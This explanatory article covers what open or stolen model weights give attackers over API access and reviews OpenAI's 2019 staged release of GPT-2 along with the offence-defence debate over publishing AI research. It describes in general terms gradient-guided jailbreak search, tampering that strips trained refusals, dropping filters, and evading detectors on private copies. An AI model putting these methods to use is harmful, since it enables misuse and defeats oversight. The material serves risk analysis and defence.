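# What attackers gain from access to an AI model's weights

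## What a person can do with the weights and not with an API

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer a closed API, a service that returns the model's answers to users' requests. People who hold the weights have white-box access, meaning they can read the model's internal states, calculate what would change its behaviour, and alter the model. Users of a closed API have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs.

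The difference between having the weights and having an API matters for security because developers equip most large models with safeguards, which are measures against misuse such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon or filtering its output. Attackers get past safeguards with either kind of access. How much more the weights help depends on the attacker's goal.

### How a language model works

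To continue a text, a language model divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These are the model's output probabilities. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability should fall on "Paris". Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Between the input and the output probabilities, the model computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called its internal states.

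Training sets the weights. The developer runs the model on a huge body of text and measures the error at each token, usually as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if *p* was 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training software then computes a gradient, which is a measure of how a small change to each weight would alter the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

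Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant, and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more probable. If the raters favour refusals, the model learns to refuse more often. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and more fine-tuning can weaken them as well as strengthen them.

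A person with the weights can also hold them fixed and use gradients to calculate how the output would change with the input. If a request is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about ten million ways to replace a single token. An API user has to send a variant to learn its effect, but someone with the weights can roughly estimate the effects of all ten million with one gradient calculation and test only the promising ones. This calculation requires the weights because it runs backwards through every layer of the model.

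### Levels of access

Grey-box access falls between the plain API and the weights. Some APIs return output probabilities along with the text. Some providers offer fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them and hosts it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. They range from models that no outsider can query to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to use. Four of these levels matter most to an attacker.

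| Level of access | What an attacker can observe | What an attacker can compute | What an attacker can change | What the provider can see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The text of each answer | Guesses about weak points, from trial and error | The input | Sees every request and answer; can filter them, ban the account and update the model |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | The text, and how probable some of the alternatives were | A score for how close each trial came to the answer wanted | The input | As above; can also stop giving out the probabilities |
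| Fine-tuning service (grey-box) | The answers of the altered model | The effect of chosen training examples on those answers | The input and, through the examples, the weights of a hosted copy | Sees the training examples as well; can reject them, test the altered copy or delete it |
| Full weights (white-box) | Every weight and internal state | Gradients for inputs and for weights, with as many trials as the hardware allows | The input, the weights, the internal states and the surrounding software | Sees nothing of what happens on a private copy and can stop none of it |

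Output probabilities help an attacker because they show how likely the model is to give a forbidden answer, not only whether it gave one. Suppose a change of wording raises that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will almost certainly refuse both times, so a user who sees only text won't learn that the change helped, while a user who sees the probabilities will see a thousandfold increase.

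A fine-tuning service comes closer to possession because the customer changes the model. But the provider still holds the altered copy and can inspect the data used to fine-tune it. Structured access means letting people use a model under controls like these without giving them the weights.

### Finding a weakness and removing a safeguard

Possession of the weights helps an attacker in two ways, and an experiment on one of them says little about the other.

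A person with the weights can use gradients to speed up the search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model itself. On a private machine, the attacker can keep searching for as long as they like. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal.

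Access to the weights helps an attacker get around a model's safeguards, but it isn't necessary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update on technical safeguards in the *International AI Safety Report*, looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. According to developers' own figures, these attacks still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries, though the rate had been falling. An experiment that attributes a high success rate to access to the weights therefore needs a comparison with what attackers achieve through inputs alone.

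An attacker with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states to weaken its safeguards. Once it has worked, the model answers harmful requests without any clever wording. An API user can do nothing comparable unless the provider sells fine-tuning. Studies of tampering, including a test of 21 open models, measure how much the refusals weaken and how much of the model's ability remains. People also tamper with models outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

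Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can tamper with it, so they have little need of jailbreaks. Searching for inputs that jailbreak a model is more useful against systems the attacker cannot alter, such as a closed model or a product another company built on the open one. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where the provider's controls and monitoring make the same flaws harder to discover directly. An attack found on one model is said to transfer if it also works on another, and the value of open weights to someone attacking a closed model depends largely on how often this happens.

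### Which safeguards survive a download

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes safeguards trained into a model's weights from safeguards placed around the model, such as content filters on its inputs and outputs.

Safeguards around the model offer little protection against someone who has the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out, which AISI calls trivial. The filter still guards against accidents and unskilled misusers, and companies can build it into their products. Monitoring and account bans don't work at all, because they require control over who reaches the model.

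Safeguards trained into a model are downloaded with its weights, so an ordinary user of an open-weight model will still meet its refusals until someone tampers with them. Developers have tried fine-tuning models to resist tampering, but AISI judges that an attacker can undo the current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered when the institute tested two leading open-weight models for hacking ability in 2026. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because the finished model then has little suppressed knowledge to release and the attacker has to supply that knowledge.

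A local copy brings two further conditions, whatever the attacker's skill. Nobody monitors it, and nobody can recall it.

The provider of a closed API can notice an account that sends hundreds of variants of a forbidden request, ban it, and use the attempts to improve its filters. If the attacker uses a private copy, the developer sees none of these attempts. This holds only if the attacker runs the model privately, and the hardware for a large model is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that even with its weights compressed to one byte each, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. The largest open models have since grown. The Kimi announcement of K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes it as "3T-class", which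 presumably means about three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, storing them would take at least 22 H200 chips, which would cost about $700,000 at the $32,000 per chip given by Solaiman and colleagues.

Renting machines by the hour is far cheaper than buying them, and small models run on a personal computer. Paying another company to host the model is cheaper still. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. But the hosting company can monitor how the model is used, as an API provider can, so attackers using the largest models have to give up some privacy to save money.

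Developers can never recall weights once they have released them. Platforms that host models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, and an attacker has no reason to.

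### Publication, leaks and theft

Outsiders can get a model's weights when the developer publishes them or when they are leaked or stolen. Publication is the usual route. Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A developer can also publish in steps, with time between them to study misuse. OpenAI tried this approach, called a staged release, with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

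A leak happens when someone with legitimate access passes the weights on. In February 2023, Meta began offering its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread over file-sharing networks, and Meta could no longer choose who received the model.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they think it could happen. Closed models are attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. A thief would get a strong model that its developer had never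 prepared for release, and that might lack the precautions a developer might take before publishing, such as filtering the training data.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An attacker who relies on published weights gets white-box access to a model somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. In late 2026 the gap is a few months of progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until the next open release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

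Other general measures give fairly similar results. Using an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its figure is no lower than Epoch's.

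The gap looks a little wider on hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from seven months earlier on the networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months, but cautioned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos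 5* (2026), from December, suggests that the gap has broadly held, because Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

AISI treats this lag as time to prepare, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. The marginal risk of each new release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible, so it depends partly on how capable the existing open models are. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another one adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that many small additions can still add up to a large increase over time.

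All these comparisons leave out the laboratories' unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer than the published one. The lag would offer no protection against someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model.

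## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish the weights, which was unusual at the time. It released three smaller versions first and the full model in November. During those nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied how people might misuse the model.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, the model could continue it coherently for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable when the subject was common on the web. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

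### What OpenAI withheld

In February OpenAI published a paper, a small version of the model with 124 million weights, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In the announcement, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a model would make it cheap to do in bulk.

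OpenAI called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. In computer security, this means telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. A year later, Shevlane and Dafoe criticised the comparison with software. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

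### A model with no refusals

GPT-2 only continued text. OpenAI had not trained it to refuse anything, so the only protection was control over who could run it. Users needed no jailbreak, and a person with the weights had no trained safeguard to remove. Anyone who could run the model could type the first lines of a fake news story and have it write the rest.

The weights gave users more than a demonstration on OpenAI's servers would have. With a private copy, people could generate any amount of text unobserved. They could also choose how the software picked among likely words, which affects how easily others can tell that a machine wrote the text. And they could fine-tune the model on a particular kind of writing. OpenAI had done this with Amazon reviews, producing a model that wrote reviews with whatever star rating the user requested. So the fear in 2019 was that people would use the model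 for harm as it was, or fine-tune it to do harmful work better.

### Four releases and four partners

MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" only in May, when it published the next model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, gives the following timeline.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
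|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

In May OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many others could already train a model as good. It also began to share the two unreleased models with outside researchers, and four institutions took part. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied misuse by extremists. The University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect the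 output of fine-tuned versions, and the University of Oregon worked on bias.

The partners received either the model or a secure interface for generating text with it. Under OpenAI's template agreement, they could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and give OpenAI any paper 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

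This was an early form of structured access, at least for the partners who worked through the interface. It was slow because each agreement took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each added partner made a hack or leak more likely. The LLaMA leak in 2023 was an example of this risk.

### Whether readers believed the text

In their first test of GPT-2, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave the three larger versions the opening of a *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each, and hand-picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article's.

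A follow-up study removed the human selection, because a spammer or propagandist would want to work at scale. A script screened out outputs with obvious defects, and readers rated the rest for clarity, accuracy and believability. OpenAI reported combined credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. The full model's small advantage came mostly from its best outputs. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

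OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a reasonable argument from marginal risk, but it works only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, and small increases across several stages can still add up. The larger increase came with that earlier model. OpenAI released it in August and said in the same post that research on credibility made it more cautious about releases.

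The scores also covered only one of the feared uses. They measured how much readers believed individual news stories written by a general-purpose model, but the people OpenAI worried about could fine-tune their copies.

### Fine-tuning for propaganda

To test what fine-tuning would add, Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, then compared the four models' outputs. Each model quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources. When the researchers used a statistical method to sort the outputs by topic, the texts formed clear groups by ideology.

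One of the models occasionally argued against its ideology for a few sentences, apparently because its source had quoted opposing views to rebut them. A larger limitation is that vocabulary and topic show only whether a text resembles propaganda. The researchers planned to survey experts and ordinary readers but had not yet done so, so nobody had measured whether the text would persuade anyone.

The experiment still showed what outsiders could do with the weights. OpenAI offered no fine-tuning service for GPT-2, so they needed a copy of the model to fine-tune it. They didn't need the largest one. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Adelani and others, who took the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI had released on the first day and fine-tuned it to write fake product and restaurant reviews that people found convincing.

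### The detector and its weakness

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, platforms could block it and the release would matter less. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it scored 88% on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. When the software generating the text chose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, the detector scored 93% even on the largest model.

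OpenAI also tried using GPT-2 to detect text it had generated. Text to which the model assigns a very high probability is more likely to have come from it, so a detector can add up the probabilities and apply a threshold. This needs either the weights or a service that returns output probabilities. The method was right 83% to 85% of the time on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely, which was less accurate than a detector based on simple word counts.

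By November OpenAI had fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text rather than generating it, into a detector that caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. If one in every hundred posts on a forum were machine-written, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, then in 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts. About five in six of the flagged posts would be genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the detector would flag only about ten of the genuine posts.

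Fine-tuning made detection harder. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an early detector fell to 76%. Middlebury's researchers also found a steep drop when they ran the extremist text they had generated through a detector built for another model, although the sample was small. But that detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators would have good reason to look more closely.

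OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers and admitted that adversaries with access to it could better evade detection. This was an early statement of the white-box problem, in which people with their own copy of a detector can check each text in private and post only those that pass. Keeping the detector on OpenAI's servers would have prevented this, but would also have made it harder for independent researchers to find its faults and improve it.

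### Who might attack, and what monitoring found

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill who acted out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was competent programmers who could build a product such as a spam tool. The highest tier was advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

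OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, and it attributed their interest to press coverage of the announcement. These discussions were less frequent by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. A few stated plans openly, but OpenAI saw no code or documentation for carrying out the spam and phishing ideas.

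This is fair evidence that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had feared. It is almost no evidence about skilled attackers, who don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers of attackers. The highest tier could train a similar model anyway, so withholding the weights would have done little more than make those attackers spend some money and time.

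### Students copy the model

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model, though its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have done so. The hardest objection to withholding the model to answer was that other people could train a copy.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. The cost was this low because a Google programme for researchers lent him the computing power. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

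After talking to other researchers, Leahy decided not to release his copy. By then he also knew that it was poor. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average −log *p* error. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy judged that the copy wrote worse than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. He still held it back, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

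Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, so his failure shows that missing training details could slow a copyist down. But the delay was short. In August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-weight model, two master's students at Brown University published a model with 1.5 billion weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* (2019) reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The students had no previous experience with language models, and the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They argued that if they could do it, many other people could too.

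They relied partly on work others had published. They took their training code from Grover, a similar model by researchers in Seattle, and divided text into tokens with a tool OpenAI had released alongside its small models. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they built a substitute from web pages linked on Reddit, following the description in OpenAI's paper. The dataset stayed in use longer than the model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

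OpenAI could reply that it had predicted this. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most had not published a full-size copy. But their restraint did not keep a full-size model from the public, because the Brown students posted their weights more than two months before OpenAI released its own, and anyone could download them.

### Grover and CTRL

Another objection to withholding weights was that it harms defenders. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained a model called Grover to write news articles and found that readers trusted its disinformation more than disinformation written by people. When they used Grover as a detector, it recognised Grover-generated text with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that strong generators should be public, because the best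 defence against a generator was to use it as a detector.

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector weakens that conclusion. It detected GPT-2's output better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same capacity did, even though RoBERTa had not generated the text. Training such a detector requires many samples of the generator's output, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May, while two of them were still private. Defenders could therefore study ordinary outputs without the weights, but they needed the weights, or a partner who had them, to test how well detection worked after GPT-2 was fine-tuned.

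The Grover team only partly followed its own argument. It published the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant. Rowan Zellers defended this in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), writing that Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage and that a serious adversary could train something larger, since the biggest Grover had cost only $35,000. He also doubted that a restricted interface would work, because one open enough for research would probably be open enough for misuse. He was dissatisfied with the vetting too, because it took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself.

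The software company Salesforce went further in September and published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest language model yet released to the public and hoped that openness would lead to models that people could control more easily. CTRL accepted codes that set the subject and style of its text, which was useful to honest users but could also help someone produce a convincing fake review. Salesforce had outsiders review the work before the release and gave an email address for discussing it.

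### Whether OpenAI exaggerated

Many researchers thought the danger was overstated. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that some critics saw "weird marketing for a trinket", and others saw a breach of academic norms or young people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

Clark concedes much of this. All the misuses on OpenAI's list did happen, he writes, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and so far they have mattered less than he expected. OpenAI had imagined attackers as capable as itself, but in practice misuse spread once simple interfaces let unskilled people use the technology. He also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments. Its work on synthetic news gave people evidence to assess, but OpenAI had nothing comparable to support its warning about impersonation.

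He also suspects that the caution backfired, and that GPT-2 would have had fewer imitators if OpenAI had simply published it, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown students' post partly fits this, since they set out to show that the model was easy to copy. But they also wanted a large model that others could build on, and Salesforce had its own reasons for developing CTRL. Nobody knows how many copies would have appeared without the delay.

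The critics were right about the timing and scale of the harm. Their charge of marketing is harder to support, because OpenAI admitted in its announcement that others could reproduce the model and that its decision might be wrong.

### What nine months of delay achieved

By November, three versions of GPT-2 had been public for three to nine months and people were doing little harm with them, so the low level of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. The more likely explanation is that the models were not yet worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without human supervision.

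That record was still useful for OpenAI's decision about the full model. The 774-million-parameter model was nearly as convincing as the full one, so three months without apparent trouble were a reason to expect little trouble from the last release. Such evidence is useful only while each model resembles the one before. If a larger model can do something the smaller ones can't, experience with the smaller ones won't show how attackers might use that ability.

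OpenAI also controlled when models like GPT-2 became available for only part of the staged release. When it published the full model, it acknowledged that larger ones had come out since August and said it was finishing the plan as a test case for other developers. Clark estimates that a model like GPT-2, which cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, would have cost about $250 in 2024. The best models of 2026 are far more expensive to copy, but open-weight developers now trail closed developers by only a few months. If a company released a leading model in stages over nine months, someone else would probably publish an equally capable one before the last stage.

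The delay produced a better detector, the studies at Cornell and Middlebury, and an agreement other laboratories could adapt. Most of this required only that a few outsiders get access before the public. In November, OpenAI described mainly research, and it's unclear whether any platform was better defended by then.

Current proposals for open-weight models still include staged release, and the risks are now greater. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies worry some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. A developer that releases a model in stages can stop if it finds misuse, but people can go on fine-tuning the versions already released.

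## The 2020 analysis: does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders?

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about GPT-2, but both sides compared it with software flaws to make their case. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether this comparison was sound. They listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them. They tentatively concluded that publishing is riskier in AI than in computer security.

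### The question and its limits

Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and have applied it to technologies such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to knowledge, asking whether disclosing a piece of research will, overall, increase or reduce the harm people deliberately do with it.

The 2020 analysis leaves out accidents and broad social effects such as unemployment or military instability. It also leaves out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, including economic growth, faster science and public oversight of laboratories. Publishing a model may therefore be the right decision even if it is bad for security, because these benefits may outweigh the harm.

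A laboratory can release a description of its results, the code, the training data, the weights or a finished tool, and it can choose who gets them and when. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing these options because each helps different people.

### Responsible disclosure as an analogy

The idea of responsible disclosure comes from older debates about openness in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued in 2004 that openness about software helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. By contrast, he argued, an army that published the location of its minefields would help its enemy and learn little from outsiders.

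In 2019 OpenAI's critics drew on this tradition as much as OpenAI did. Richard Socher of Salesforce, whose team published the CTRL model, argued that researchers need access to such models to guard against misuse, as they do in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI waited several months.

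The analogy to software flaws is weak because a software maker can usually repair them. GPT-2 exposed people's readiness to trust fluent text, which no company can fix with an update. Delaying publication is useful only if someone can use the time to build a defence.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculated how often a head start for selected defenders would work. It succeeds if they deploy their protection before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release. If both times are random with constant average rates, the chance of success is

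μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' rate of deployment per year, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine. Commey chose these values as an illustration. For a software company that can patch in weeks, the same formula gives a much better result.

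OpenAI (2024) still used the analogy five years after GPT-2. In a comment to a US government agency, it suggested that the developer of a model with severe risks might warn infrastructure providers before a wide release. This is closer to the original practice, because an electricity company, for example, can repair its own systems.

### What attackers gain

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers with enough expertise and money may make the discovery themselves, and other attackers may learn it from them.

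Attackers might also get the knowledge because another researcher publishes it. People who want to release a model often argue that someone else soon will, so their own release changes nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this argument out of their analysis. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the others to, the result becomes public even if all five would have preferred to keep it private. For the same reason, they exclude the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print.

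A rule for the whole field works only if the field follows it. Connor Leahy, the student who copied GPT-2 in Munich, withheld his version, but the Brown students published theirs. A laboratory that holds back while its rivals publish gives up the benefits of openness and protects few people. Commey therefore counts releases by competitors and foreign laboratories among the substitutes available to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is better suited to people writing norms for a field, while Commey's approach is better suited to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model when its rivals will publish anyway.

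Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply the research, which depends on whether they notice and understand it and on how much else they need for an attack. Some publications contain everything required, while others are useless without a large investment. Knowledge meant for defence, such as the design of a detector, can also help attackers.

### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Less capable people can't use it, and more capable people would probably have found it without help.

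Publishing some kinds of knowledge helps a wider range of attackers than publishing others. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If a researcher publishes working code that exploits a software flaw, people with almost no skill gain as well.

An AI publication may include a scientific insight, code and model weights, each of which helps different people. The insight is most useful to strong researchers who had nearly reached it themselves. The code is more useful to weaker researchers, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. The weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train the model, so the value of the weights depends on how much computing power training takes.

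*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which extends the framework to open models, puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 70B at an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and the cost of renting hardware to run it at about $4 an hour. With $1,700, a thousandth of the lower training estimate, someone who downloaded the weights could run the model for about 18 days.

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has trained a model that writes persuasive scam messages, and three attackers want one like it within a year. They are a novice who has a laptop but can't program, a small group with skilled programmers but little money, and a state with its own AI researchers and data centres. The table shows each attacker's chance of getting an equally good model if the laboratory publishes nothing, and how many percentage points each kind of publication adds to that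 chance.

| Attacker | Chance without publication | Added by the paper | Added by the weights | Added by the weights and an easy app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 0 points | 10 points | 79 points |
| Small group | 5% | 5 points | 86 points | 90 points |
| State | 90% | 8 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Publication raises an attacker's chance of having such a model by the chance that they would otherwise lack one, multiplied by the chance that they can use what the laboratory published. The small group would otherwise lack one in 95% of cases and could get the weights to work in 90%, so publishing the weights adds 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percentage points. Publishing the paper adds only 5 points because the group can't pay for the training.

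The state gains little from any of these publications, but that is a poor reason to publish if the laboratory is worried about the small group. The novice gains little from the weights until someone builds an app around them. Solaiman and colleagues make a similar point about real systems in *Beyond Release*. They note that easy interfaces let malicious people with few computer skills use both open-weight and closed models. The table measures access, not harm. A state could do far more damage with the same model than a novice could, but there are far more novices.

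The zone also moves over time. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 training an equally good model would in theory have cost $450,000. As training gets cheaper, more attackers can train their own models instead of relying on published weights. But the largest models have become harder for a small group to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026.

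### What defenders gain

A publication can give defenders an idea for a defence or alert them to a danger. Like attackers, they gain little if they would have had the idea anyway. The alert is most valuable when a technology has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew of this one. If there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology, defenders don't need a paper to learn of it. To benefit, they must also be able to understand and apply what they learn.

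One of the three factors Shevlane and Dafoe add for defenders is how many more people will work on a solution after the publication. There may be few, because researchers may find attacks more interesting. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that 11 of 16 AI security surveys cited more papers on attacks than on defences. This is only a rough sign of where researchers put their effort, because the most lopsided surveys were each about a particular kind of attack.

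Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. A small change may fix a superficial weakness, but a weakness in a system's basic design may be impossible to remove. If defenders can't prevent an attack, they may still be able to stop or deter attackers by detecting it, although some attacks are too powerful for any defence.

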